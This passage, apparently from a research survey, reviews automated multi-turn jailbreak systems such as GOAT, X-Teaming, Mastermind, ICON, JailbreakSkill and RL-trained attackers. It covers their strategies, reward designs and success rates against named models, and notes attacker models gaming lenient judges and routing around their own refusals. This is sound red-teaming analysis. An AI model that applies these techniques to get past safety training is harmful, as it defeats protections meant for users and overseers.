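Folded prompts have worked on some newer models but not others. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold for success and found average success rates of 64% on GPT-4.1 and 47% on Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each resisted all 500 prompts they received. The study did not also test the original conversations on those two models, so it is unclear whether they had learned to spot the folded format or would have resisted these attacks in any form.

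In PsychJail, Feng and colleagues trained a small attacker model to choose among 40 persuasion tactics over conversations of up to five turns. Against four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, its average success rate was 87.3%, and the median successful attack took one turn. Depending on the target, the attacker succeeded on 63% to 71% of goals within one turn and on 80% to 94% within three.

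The training encouraged this. The attacker model's reward for a conversation depended on

$$\max_{t} \frac{s_t}{t}$$

where $s_t$ is the judge's score at turn $t$, so a success at turn two earned half as much as the same success at turn one. Feng and colleagues expected the attacker to need several turns anyway, because a target with safety training would refuse a request made cold. In practice, a well-disguised opening message worked most of the time. When they removed the preference for early success, attacks on one target took longer and their success rate fell from 93.0% to 90.4%, so the attacker gained nothing from taking its time.

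The later turns still helped. The second added 11 to 28 percentage points, and the third added only one to three more. PsychJail's opening messages did about as well as the best single-turn method in the study, which averaged 63.6%, so most of its lead came from the later turns. But using several turns doesn't guarantee a strong attack. CoA, an older multi-turn method, averaged 5.8% in the same tests, far below every single-turn method.

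### Context or more tries

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need three success rates from the same attacker. Let $S(1)$ be its success rate with one prompt, $S_{\text{conv}}(n)$ its rate within $n$ turns of a conversation, and $S_{\text{rewrite}}(n)$ its rate within $n$ prompts when the target's history is wiped after each one. The total gain then splits in two:

$$S_{\text{conv}}(n) - S(1) = \underbrace{S_{\text{rewrite}}(n) - S(1)}_{\text{more tries}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{conv}}(n) - S_{\text{rewrite}}(n)}_{\text{context}}$$

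The "more tries" part includes whatever the attacker learns from failed attempts. The "context" part can be negative if earlier refusals make the target more likely to refuse again. The comparisons by AutoAdv, MultiBreak and Cisco all lack the middle figure, $S_{\text{rewrite}}(n)$. Zhang and colleagues warn that one multi-turn method may beat another through "simply a larger search budget", and a conversation may beat a single prompt for the same reason.

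Repeating an attack can raise its success rate considerably. When Song and colleagues ran their scripts against the open model Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 48.0% after one run, 80.1% after five and 86.1% after ten, according to the stricter of their two judges on that model. The scripts were identical each time, so the 38-point gain came entirely from randomness in the target's replies.

The most direct evidence on context is from Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took successful conversations from two attack systems, X-Teaming and TROJail, deleted the attacker's earliest prompts, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. They measured how few of the final prompts could reach the original score, within a small tolerance.

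On average, about half of an attack's prompts were enough for it to succeed. For two-turn attacks, the average share needed was 73% with X-Teaming and 68% with TROJail. A two-turn attack needs either one prompt or both, so the last prompt alone must have been enough in about 54% of X-Teaming cases and 64% of TROJail cases. For five-turn X-Teaming attacks, the average share was 51%, or between two and three prompts out of five. These figures probably understate the value of context a little, because the target generates a new reply to each shortened attack, and one that succeeds by chance still counts as a success.

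Too much conversation history can even hinder an attack. Wei, Lee and Erichson gave failed five-turn attacks another five turns. Some continued from the full conversation, and others from a replay of only the prompts needed to recover their most successful point. With X-Teaming, the full history raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points across six targets, compared with 17.4 points for the trimmed version. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% with the full history and to 33.9% with the trimmed one. The trimmed version also uses extra queries to find the right place to restart, which may account for some of its advantage.

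More tries therefore probably explain much of the reported gain from multi-turn attacks, and could explain nearly all of it for AutoAdv. Context also has an effect, but a less consistent one. Longer attacks usually needed some of their earlier prompts, while folding a conversation into one message changed success rates by between -8 and +14 points, depending on the target and the layout.

The folding and deletion experiments both began with prompts that someone had already found, so neither shows that an attacker could have found them without the conversation. For example, a reader who learns from the library chatbot that the last chapter contains a wedding can then ask about it. The same question might have worked as an opening message, but the reader would have had no reason to think of it.

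## Choosing single-turn strategies during a conversation

The target's replies supply facts to ask about and also indicate whether the current approach is working. Combined attacks use this feedback to choose among single-turn strategies during the conversation.

### Three ways to join strategies

An attacker can use strategies one after another. For example, a reader might approach the library chatbot as a teacher, get a refusal, and then ask about a fictional book club. An attacker can also layer several strategies in one prompt. The reader posing as a teacher could also ask for two summaries, one for students who have finished the book and one for those who haven't. Or an attacker can assign strategies to stages before the conversation begins, such as starting with general talk about themes, then taking the teacher's role, and ending with the marking key.

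The same formula covers all three. With $x$ for the goal, $H_{t-1}$ for the conversation so far and $S_t$ for the set of strategies in use at turn $t$, the attacker model $A$ writes

$$q_t \sim A(x, S_t, H_{t-1})$$

$S_t$ contains one strategy in a sequence, where it changes between turns, and several in a layered prompt. A plan fixes $S_1, \dots, S_n$ in advance, but the attacker model can still read each reply before writing the next prompt. Many systems mix these methods.

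Seven strategies give 127 combinations for one prompt and about 33 billion for five prompts in a row. A system can't try them all, so it needs a way to choose.

The alternative is to keep asking for the same thing, which works badly. In *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) compared a direct request with repeating the request, slightly reworded, after each refusal, and with building up to it from safe topics. Against GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and the build-up 71%. The other three targets showed the same pattern, and repetition never raised the success rate by more than six percentage points over the direct request. Minor rewording is a weak baseline, though, since even PAIR can change a prompt's whole framing between attempts.

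### GOAT's choice at each turn

GOAT, which Pavlova and colleagues at Meta published in October 2024, is the clearest early system to combine single-turn strategies in a conversation. Its attacker model receives a name, a definition and some example conversations for each of seven techniques, most of them familiar from single-prompt jailbreaks. Two try to control how the target model words its reply, for instance by asking for a particular opening. Three mix the forbidden request with acceptable ones, or ask for a safe answer alongside an unsafe one. The other two give the target a hypothetical setting or a character to play. A tester can add another technique by describing it in ordinary language, without training the attacker model further.

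At every turn, the attacker model writes four things in a fixed order:

1. an observation about the target's last reply
2. a thought about what that reply means for the goal
3. a strategy, which names the technique or techniques to use next
4. the message to send

Only the message goes to the target. The attacker model keeps its notes in its own record for the next turn. It can use one technique at a time or layer several. The attacker model assesses its own progress, so GOAT uses no judge during the conversation. Afterwards, a judge reads all the target's replies and counts the attack as a success if any reply is unsafe.

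Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, with at most five turns per conversation. They chose that limit so that each conversation would fit into the short context window of Llama 2, the oldest target. With ten conversations per goal, GOAT succeeded on 97% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B, 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, and 85%, its lowest rate, against Llama 2 7B. These targets date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are poor evidence about current models.

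The comparison with Crescendo, which escalates gradually, is more useful. The researchers rebuilt Crescendo with the same attacker model and gave it the same limit of five requests. GOAT did better against every target, both with one conversation per goal and with ten. The limit probably hurt Crescendo more, since gradual escalation needs more turns to reach its peak. The result therefore shows that GOAT is faster, but not which method would do better in a longer conversation.

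In successful conversations with Llama 3.1, the attacker model overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical setting, often with a character for the target to play. By the last turn, its choices were more evenly spread and included splitting the topic, asking for two contrasting answers and dictating how the reply should begin. This order makes sense because a setting established early can make later requests look like part of the same task.

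However, the pattern comes only from successful conversations. If the attacker model opened its failed conversations in the same way, the hypothetical setting may not be why the others succeeded. The study also reports no comparison with an attacker that picks techniques at random. Pavlova and colleagues left the question of which combinations are most effective, and in which order, to future work.

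### An example with the library chatbot

Suppose GOAT's attacker model has to get a novel's ending from the library chatbot. It notes that a plain question would probably fail, so it chooses a hypothetical setting and asks what a book club might discuss after finishing the novel. The chatbot suggests some themes and adds that readers often talk about the wedding in the last chapter.

The chatbot will discuss the last chapter but has not said who gets married, so the attacker model keeps the hypothetical book club setting and adds a character by asking the chatbot to play one of the club's members. The chatbot replies in character that the wedding surprised everyone, but it still does not name the couple.

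Next, the attacker model splits the topic by asking for the couple's names along with several things the library would provide, such as a list of the main characters and a note on the setting. The chatbot supplies everything except the names. This narrow refusal suggests that the book club is still acceptable and that the problem is the direct question about the couple.

The attacker model therefore keeps the setting, drops the list and asks for two versions of the club's notes, one for newcomers and one for members who have finished the book. The second version contains the ending, so the judge marks the attempt as a success.

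A plan written in advance could have used the same techniques in the same order only by luck, because nobody could have known how the list would fail. The last message might also have worked on its own. The deletion experiments with real attacks suggest that this is common.

### Plans that change during the conversation

GOAT chooses its approach one turn at a time. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) adds a plan for the whole conversation and divides the work among four agents, which are language models with separate instructions. A planner writes a varied set of plans for each goal. Each plan contains a character for the attacker to play, a context, a general approach and stages that lead from a neutral topic to the goal. An attacker turns the current stage into a prompt, a verifier scores the reply from 1 to 5, and a prompt optimiser rewrites prompts that lower the score.

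If the verifier's score stays level or rises, the attack moves to the next stage. If it falls, the optimiser revises the prompt, usually up to four times. When a plan runs out of stages without success, the planner uses the conversation so far to add new ones, keeping the same character and context. Against the library chatbot, a plan might cast the attacker as a theatre director adapting the novel. If the chatbot has described every scene but the last when the plan ends, the planner could add a stage about the set for the final act.

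With up to seven turns per conversation, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench test goals against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. The successful attacks took about four turns on average. For two Claude models, X-Teaming used higher limits of 50 plans and ten turns, which allow 500 turns per goal, not counting rewrites. With these limits, it succeeded 67.9% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

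These rates may be somewhat too high, because the same verifier guided the attack and scored its success. Rahman and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of HarmBench's classifiers and found 84.5% agreement.

In the SoK review, Li and colleagues tested whether choosing strategies during the conversation helps. They built three versions of X-Teaming and ran them on JailbreakBench goals with equal limits on turns and retries. The first followed a fixed sequence of strategies, the second adjusted its choices based on feedback, and the third used agents that reasoned about the replies and revised the plan.

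| Target model | Fixed sequence | Adjusted by feedback | Revised by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The system succeeded more often on all four targets when it had more freedom to change its strategy. The versions also differed in their planning resources, so the freedom to choose doesn't explain all of the gains. Even the fixed sequence worked about half the time against GPT-4o, which means much of the attack's strength didn't depend on adapting. In component tests by Zhang and colleagues, the method of writing prompts accounted for most of the variation in success.

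The order of the stages can also matter for some targets. In another of the review's experiments, the attacker asked a series of preparatory questions before the final request. Against a Llama 3 model, the final request succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more harmful, 48% when they came in random order and 46% when they all stayed mild. Against Mistral, the steady and random orders both reached 100%. Raising the harmfulness in even steps worked best on average, but a slow start and a late jump worked better on some of the more resistant models, so using a single plan for every target will waste effort on some of them.

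*PLAGUE* divides every attack into three phases, called Primer, Planner and Finisher, and testers can plug different methods into each. Attacks built this way succeeded 81.4% of the time against OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% against Claude Opus 4.1.

### Separating the plan from the wording

X-Teaming's planner invents new plans for each goal. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mastermind, a system that gives its planner a collection of strategies that worked before. Each strategy is described abstractly, without the details of the conversation it came from. For example, if a theatre director had got one novel's ending from the library chatbot, the entry might describe a professional who needs the missing part to finish a job. The planner could then reuse the strategy for a different book with a different profession.

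The system first filled its library by trying to get a single open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to comply with 200 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the later tests. Another model extracted the strategies from the successful conversations and merged near-duplicates.

For a new goal, Mastermind looks up strategies that worked on similar requests, and a planner model arranges them into steps, each with a description of the reply it should produce. A second model, the executor, writes the prompts. A third, the controller, compares each reply with the expected one and decides whether to continue, retry the step or abandon the plan. On a retry, the new exchange replaces the failed one in the conversation, so the target's refusal is no longer in its context.

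If a whole plan fails, the system changes the combination of strategies. It represents each combination as a row of ones and zeros,

$$z = (z_1, z_2, \dots, z_N), \qquad z_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $z_k = 1$ means that strategy $k$ is part of the plan. It then mixes the rows that scored best, flips a few entries at random and tries the resulting plans. This resembles breeding, with strategies in the place of genes. Because the search works on ideas and leaves the sentences to the executor, every combination it tries can still become a coherent conversation.

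Mastermind's average success rate was 87% across 200 HarmBench goals and 15 target models, compared with 70% for X-Teaming and 37% for Crescendo. GPT-5 was the most resistant target, with success rates of 60% for Mastermind and 44% for X-Teaming.

The team also attacked GPT-5 on a sample of 50 goals, adding the parts one by one. The executor alone succeeded 30% of the time. Adding the planner raised the rate to 46%, then the controller raised it to 56% and the stored strategies to 66%. Each of the last two increases represents only five goals.

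These tests give inconsistent estimates of the library's value. In the component test, the library added ten points to the success rate. But when the researchers varied the library's size, the reported rate rose from about 36% with no stored strategies to 66% with all of them, a gain of 30 points. They do not explain why the starting points differ. The choice of planning model mattered at least as much. The full system succeeded against GPT-5 about 65% of the time with DeepSeek V3 as planner, but only about 30% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B, which was no better than the executor without a planner. A stored list of strategies evidently does little for a model that cannot plan well, and some reasoning models can now attack without a library.

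### Matching the framing to the request

Mastermind finds suitable strategies by looking up similar requests. In *ICON*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly which kinds of framing suit which kinds of request. They chose five types of harmful request, with ten examples of each, and manually placed every example in five contexts. They then sent all 250 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a judge score the replies. The best context varied with the type of request.

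The same thing would happen on a smaller scale in a library. A teacher's request for a marking key sounds natural if it covers the plot of a set text, but odd if it covers the ending of a thriller published last week. A question about that ending would sound more natural from a book reviewer.

The differences may be smaller than they look, because Lin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each type of request. If $s$ is the average score for one context, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the five, the published figure is

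$$100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The best context always gets 100 and the worst always gets 0, even if their original scores were almost equal. A zero therefore means only that a context scored lowest, although the researchers describe one such case as a complete failure. Each figure is also based on only ten requests.

ICON sorts a new request into one of ten types and picks the context that suited that type best. It then writes a three-turn conversation in advance. The first two turns establish an authoritative-looking setting, and the last makes the request. If the attack fails, ICON revises the final request up to three times. If it still fails, ICON switches to another context and starts again.

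How the attacker revises the request depends on how the last attempt failed. ICON distinguishes an open refusal from a reply that sounds cooperative but leaves out the substance. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) makes the same distinction in its strategy library, which has one set of strategies for getting past refusals and another for improving weak answers. An attacker that has already obtained a vague account of the novel's last chapter needs more detail, and disguising the request in a new way could lose that progress.

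ICON succeeded on an average of 97.1% of 200 requests across eight models, including 97.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96.5% with GPT-5.1. The older methods were close, at 91.4% for ActorAttack, which builds a conversation around a person or thing connected with the topic, and 90.4% for Crescendo. ICON's main advantage was speed, as it passed 70% within five prompts, while ActorAttack needed nearly 70 prompts to reach 85%. On GPT-5.1, ICON had the highest success rate, but ActorAttack and X-Teaming both got higher average scores for harmfulness.

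Against Gemini 3 Pro, the matching step, based on an idea the researchers call "intent-context coupling", contributed less to the success rate than revising the final request. The full system succeeded 92.5% of the time. With a randomly chosen context, it succeeded 86.0% of the time, although the quality of the replies fell. Without the revisions, it succeeded 56.0% of the time. An attacker who can keep adjusting the request can therefore often succeed even with an unsuitable context.

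All three studies tested GPT-4o, and their results for the same attacks differ widely.

| Attack on GPT-4o | X-Teaming study | Mastermind study | ICON study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 46.0% | 44% | 86.5% |
| ActorAttack | 84.5% | 28% | 95.5% |
| X-Teaming | 94.3% | 81% | 94.0% |
| Mastermind | not tested | 93% | not tested |
| ICON | not tested | not tested | 99.0% |

The studies used different requests, budgets and judges. ICON's threshold was especially low, since it counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This helps explain why its success rates for recent models are much higher than those in Cisco's multi-turn tests. Each new system did best in its own study, but ActorAttack's success rate ranged from 28% to 95.5% across studies, a larger difference than any new system's reported lead. Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative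 than the success rates themselves.

### How prompted attackers fail

The attacker models in these systems follow written instructions and usually have no special training for the task. They commonly lose sight of the goal. For example, an attacker that responds only to the latest message can spend five turns discussing the novelist's childhood with the library chatbot. Li, He and colleagues found this weakness in Crescendo and other methods that improvise each turn, and designed Mastermind's planner to prevent it. The planner's 16-point gain against GPT-5 could come from keeping the attacker focused on the goal. But the planner was also a different and probably stronger model than the executor, so some of the gain may come from better ideas.

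A conversation can also stay on the right subject but drift into a context that doesn't suit the request. Lin and colleagues describe attacks that fail this way, where rewording won't help. X-Teaming risks this when it extends a failed plan, because it keeps the original character and context, such as a theatre director, even if they have aroused suspicion.

Long conversations can make it harder for the attacker model to keep track of what has been said. In one test of X-Teaming, the success rate rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the growing history may dilute the context for both models. However, the percentages are consistent with a set of 41 goals. If that was the size of the set, the drop is a difference of two goals and could easily be chance.

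*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) criticised GOAT for adding every prompt and all its reasoning to a growing record. The paper's system, GALA, instead keeps a short progress report of the strategies already tried, the information obtained, the information still missing and an estimate of how close the attack is to its goal. For the library chatbot, GALA might record that there is a wedding in the last chapter, that the couple's names are missing and that the book club worked better than the teacher. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3.1 models, GALA succeeded on 87% to 92% of JailbreakBench goals within five turns, with a second try after a failure. Those figures are for the whole system, which also learns from earlier attempts.

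An attacker model can also fail by discussing a strategy instead of using it. Pavlova and colleagues saw attacker models respond to the description of a technique without carrying it out. Such a model might send the library chatbot a message about the benefits of posing as a teacher, which would only reveal the plan. MASTERKEY's untrained model made a similar mistake when it followed the jailbreaks it was supposed to reword. GOAT's format reduces the risk by separating the reasoning from the message, but the attacker model still has to put the right text in each part. The instructions are long and the target's replies add to them, so a weak model can easily get confused.

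Finally, the attacker model may refuse to take part. Pavlova and colleagues note that Llama 2 70B, which has safety training, is less likely to conduct these conversations than a model without it. Chen and colleagues picked attackers with weaker safety training. The models that plan best often come from developers who also train them to refuse, so choosing an attacker that refuses less can mean accepting weaker planning.

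Splitting the work between models can get around refusals by the attacker model. X-Teaming used GPT-4o to write plans and an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, to write the prompts, so the commercial model never had to conduct the attack. ICON used GPT-4o for every part of the attacker. This suggests that attacker refusals are an obstacle for some designs but not a dependable safeguard.

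## Attackers that learn from their own attempts

GOAT and X-Teaming start every goal with the same instructions, regardless of how the last one went. Other systems use what they learned from earlier attempts. Some track which strategies have worked and try the best ones first. Some write new strategies, as AutoDAN-Turbo does when it compares a failed prompt with a better one. Others train the attacker model to write better attacks without looking up past strategies.

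### Which strategy to try first

An attacker with 16 strategies and ten prompts per request can't try every strategy, so the order matters. Always starting with the strategy that has the best average is a poor rule early on, because a strategy that failed on its only try may have failed by chance and would never be tried again.

JailbreakSkill, the system that Wen and colleagues built, uses a standard statistical answer to this problem, the upper confidence bound. It ranks each strategy $j$ by

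$$U_j = \bar{z}_j + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{z}_j$ is the judge's average score for the strategy, $n_j$ is the number of times the system has tried it, and $N$ is the number of tries for all strategies together. The second term is a bonus for having been tried rarely. The weight $\beta$, which Wen and colleagues set to 0.45, controls the size of the bonus.

Suppose an attacker has two strategies for the library chatbot, and a judge scores replies from 0 to 1. Posing as a teacher has averaged 0.6 over ten tries, and the fictional book club has averaged 0.5 over two. That makes 12 tries in all, so the two strategies score

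$$0.6 + 0.45\sqrt{\frac{\ln 12}{10}} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 + 0.45\sqrt{\frac{\ln 12}{2}} \approx 1.00$$

The book club goes first on the next novel, despite its lower average. If it then scores zero, its average over three tries drops to 0.33 and its rank score to 0.75, so the teacher, now at 0.83, ranks first again.

JailbreakSkill keeps separate averages for each category of harm and updates them after every prompt. It sends each prompt as a new single-turn attack and tries each strategy at most once per request. With a limit of ten prompts per request, it succeeded on 72.0% of AdvBench requests and 68.1% of HarmBench requests, averaged over eight target models. Trying the strategies in random order would have given 63.9% and 60.7%, according to a calculation that replayed recorded results for each strategy. The ranking also reduced the average number of prompts per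 request from about six to between four and five.

Better ordering can't add much more. When Wen and colleagues tried all 16 strategies once on every request, at least one worked on 72.6% of the requests in the two sets combined. The ranked system reached about 70% with ten tries. To do much better, an attacker needs more tries or new strategies.

### New strategies from failures

After this first pass, JailbreakSkill collects the requests that defeated every strategy it tried and groups them by category. A model reads the failed attempts and looks for a common cause. For instance, if the library chatbot had refused every prompt that mentioned the last chapter, the model might identify that phrase as what reveals the attack. The system then refines an existing strategy, combines several, or writes a new one for a kind of failure that existing strategies don't cover. It keeps the resulting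 strategy if at least one of the unsolved requests succeeds with it. This is a weak test, since a request that has failed ten times may succeed on the eleventh by luck.

One discovered strategy presents the request as an unfinished document for the target to complete. For the library chatbot, this might be a catalogue entry that stops just before the ending. Wen and colleagues describe the strategy as novel, but their starting library already contained code completion and table filling, which also rely on a model's tendency to finish what it's given.

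On the five targets that went through this second stage, the average success rate rose by 17.5 percentage points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. However, the first stage allowed 10 prompts per request, and the second allowed up to 20 more. TAP, which carries nothing over from one request to the next, also improved when allowed more prompts.

| Method and test set | Up to 10 prompts | Up to 30 prompts | Gain |
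|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill, AdvBench | 56.7% | 74.2% | 17.5 points |
| TAP, AdvBench | 62.8% | 75.1% | 12.3 points |
| JailbreakSkill, HarmBench | 54.5% | 67.9% | 13.4 points |
| TAP, HarmBench | 39.8% | 51.1% | 11.3 points |

Much of the gain could therefore come from extra tries. The best evidence that the new strategies mattered comes from GPT-5.4, where JailbreakSkill rose from 13.9% to 62.5% on AdvBench while TAP rose from 19.6% to 28.5%. Excluding GPT-5.4, JailbreakSkill's average gain on AdvBench was just under ten points, less than TAP's 13. New strategies seem to help most when the old ones rarely work.

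### Rewriting the attack program

JailbreakSkill can change its strategies but not the program that runs them. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) removed that restriction by letting a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run software, edit the whole program that generates the attacks. In each cycle, the agent reads the latest results, forms a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, edits the program and runs it. The agent keeps the edit if the overall score rises and undoes it otherwise.

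To find out how much this freedom helped, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. All three started with the same nine techniques.

| What the agent could change | Highest success rate | Average from cycle 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, such as how often to use each technique | 55% | 46% |
| Numbers, plus new strategies written as text | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

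The numbers-only version soon stopped improving. It could shift its effort towards the starting techniques that worked on GPT-4.1, but then had nothing left to tune. JailbreakSkill's ranking is similarly limited by its library.

The other two versions, an agent that could only add strategies and one that could rewrite everything, had almost the same peak performance but differed greatly in how steadily they performed. The averages presumably include cycles whose edits the agent later undid, so they partly reflect how often an experiment went wrong. The overall score also gave some weight to variety and novelty, and each new text strategy stopped counting as novel after a cycle or two. The agent with full access got around this by writing code that merged several techniques into one prompt. It also chose techniques according to the type of request, as ICON does with its contexts.

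Gautam and colleagues conclude that giving the agent more options produced better attacks each time. The averages fit that conclusion, but they come from one target model and one run of each version. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the advantage would grow or shrink against a more resistant target.

### Training the attacker model

All of these systems store what they learn as text, numbers or code, and the attacker model's weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The attacker model makes many attempts, a judge scores them, and training makes the kind of text that scored well more likely. Most of the recent systems use a method that compares attempts at the same goal with one another. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, the attempt receives the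 credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

A successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one scores 0. If one of four attempts gets the library chatbot to reveal an ending, that attempt gets a credit of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. Training then makes the successful prompt more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all four fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

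Training is hard to start if the attacker model refuses to write attacks, because it never earns a reward and has no success to imitate. *SEMA* found that, without a preparatory stage designed to overcome such refusals, a small Llama model kept refusing throughout its training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that even models with their safety training removed did not automatically attack well, and had to learn to exploit a target's weaknesses.

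Training on conversations is also harder because it requires identifying which turn led to success and keeping the attacker model on its original goal.

### Which turn earned the success

Suppose an attacker model has two three-turn conversations with the library chatbot about the same novel. In conversation A, the first prompt gets the chatbot to reveal most of the ending, but the next two achieve little, and the judge scores the turns 0.6, 0 and 0.1. In conversation B, two general questions set up a third that gets the chatbot to reveal half the ending, and the scores are 0, 0 and 0.5.

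Suppose the replies in conversation A score 0.7 in total but the last one scores only 0.1, while conversation B scores 0.5 both in total and on its last reply. If training credits every prompt with its conversation's total, A's weak last prompt gets more credit than B's good one. If it counts only the last reply, A's excellent opening gets too little credit. Researchers call the difficulty of crediting each prompt fairly the credit assignment problem.

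Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, give each turn its own credit, which depends only on what happened from that turn onwards. Let $r_t$ be the judge's score at turn $t$ and $R_t$ the sum of the scores from turn $t$ to the end. With bars for averages over all conversations about the same goal,

$$R_t - \bar{R}_t = (r_t - \bar{r}_t) + (R_{t+1} - \bar{R}_{t+1})$$

The first bracket measures how much better than average the prompt did immediately, and the second measures the same for the rest of the conversation. In the example, A's opening gets $0.3 - 0.2 = +0.1$, because it did well itself but the rest of the conversation went worse than average. At the third turn, B's prompt gets +0.2 and A's gets −0.2, so both good prompts now earn credit and the bad one loses it.

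Park and colleagues tested two ways of weighting the brackets, which performed about equally well. The better version succeeded 98.26% of the time, compared with 86.58% for SEMA, across four small open models and three sets of requests, with up to three conversations of five turns each.

That 12-point lead is weak evidence about credit assignment, because the systems differed in several other ways. Park and colleagues had to rebuild SEMA, and they gave it a smaller, older attacker model than their own and a different training judge from the original. MJ also reads the target's replies, whereas SEMA writes all its prompts in advance. The comparison counted a success at any turn, although SEMA's training rewards only the last reply. When Park and colleagues judged only the last reply of a single conversation, the two systems tied at about 71% against the model used as the target in training,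 though MJ still led by 57% to 44% on other models.

A fairer test used the same attacker model throughout and changed only how training assigned credit. With one conversation per goal, turn-by-turn credit raised the success rate by about four points over crediting every turn with the final score. Precise credit helped less when the attacker could start again. With three conversations per goal, the gain shrank to about one point, and one of the two turn-by-turn versions did slightly worse than the simple method against the target model used in training.

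Crediting each prompt for the results of later turns mattered more. When Park and colleagues rewarded each prompt only for its immediate result, success against the training target fell from 97.3% to 90.6%, and the average on other models fell from 78.9% to 73.1%. Some prompts evidently help by preparing for later ones. Even so, MJ's successful attacks took only 1.67 turns on average, compared with 3.06 for SEMA. MJ's reward adds up the scores for all five turns, so an attack that succeeds early can keep scoring. The training therefore favours speed, much as PsychJail's does.

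The attackers' success also depended on which model they trained against. MJ's attackers trained against Llama 3.1 8B had success rates of no more than 33% on any of the three request sets against GPT-OSS-20B, a more resistant open model from OpenAI. After training against GPT-OSS-20B directly, they averaged between 88% and 96% on it.

### Keeping hold of the goal

An attacker model can also earn high scores by moving the conversation away from the original goal until the target is answering harmless questions. *SEMA* calls this problem intent drift. A slight drift can help, since it makes the target less likely to refuse, but after a large one the answers no longer serve the original goal and don't count as a jailbreak.

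ActorAttack builds its conversations around people and things related to the harmful request. In an example from *SEMA*, an attempt to get a guide to identity theft ended with a question about how a well-known impostor had influenced modern security. Against GPT-OSS-20B, 88.3% of ActorAttack's attempts on AdvBench drew a reply with no refusal phrase, but a language model judging the content classified only 6.5% as successes.

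SEMA limits drift by planning the whole conversation before sending anything. A polite deflection from the target therefore can't change its later messages, but SEMA can't use anything the target reveals either. The reward also discourages drift by multiplying a score for how closely the final reply matches the original goal by a combined score for harm and detail, so a long, detailed answer to the wrong question scores close to zero.

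When the researchers removed the score for matching the goal from the reward, the average success rate on AdvBench fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. When they rewarded the attacker model only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The targets never refused these questions, but none of the attacks succeeded. A lenient judge does more harm in training than in final evaluation, because an attacker model trained on its scores will learn to exploit the leniency.

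With the full reward, SEMA succeeded on an average of 75.0% of HarmBench goals in a single attempt across three small target models. The next-best method in the study reached 55.1%, and GOAT reached 18.9%. SEMA scored higher on AdvBench, at 80.1%, but 80% of those goals were also in its training data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues take the opposite approach to SEMA by training the attacker model on the target's replies and scoring each turn separately. Deflections in those replies can make the attacker drift from its goal, so a second score checks whether its prompts stay faithful to that goal. To guard against another kind of drift, they gave a score of zero to messages in which the attacker stopped attacking and began to answer the forbidden request itself.

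### Variety and habit

A developer who uses a trained attacker to find weaknesses wants it to find many different ones. Success rates don't measure variety, because an attacker can succeed on every goal with the same trick.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured variety with embeddings, which place similar texts close together. For each goal $b$, Tava had the attacker model write eight attacks and calculated $d_b$, the average distance between all the pairs. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one gives

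$$\text{diversity retained} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

In three training runs, diversity fell to between 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied at first, as if the model were exploring, and then narrowed. Hypothetical framing, such as fiction or thought experiments, grew from 14% of the successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

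The mix of successful strategies varied between runs. In one, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of the final successes, while in another, four types of strategy each accounted for between 17% and 32%. Both runs lost a similar amount of diversity by the embedding measure, so attacks can become more alike even when their strategy labels remain varied.

Embedding distance is also biased, because longer texts tend to score as more alike and the attacks grew longer during training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, diversity fell less but still clearly, ending at about 0.7. The labels are not fully independent of this measure, because a program assigned them using the same embeddings and nobody checked them by hand.

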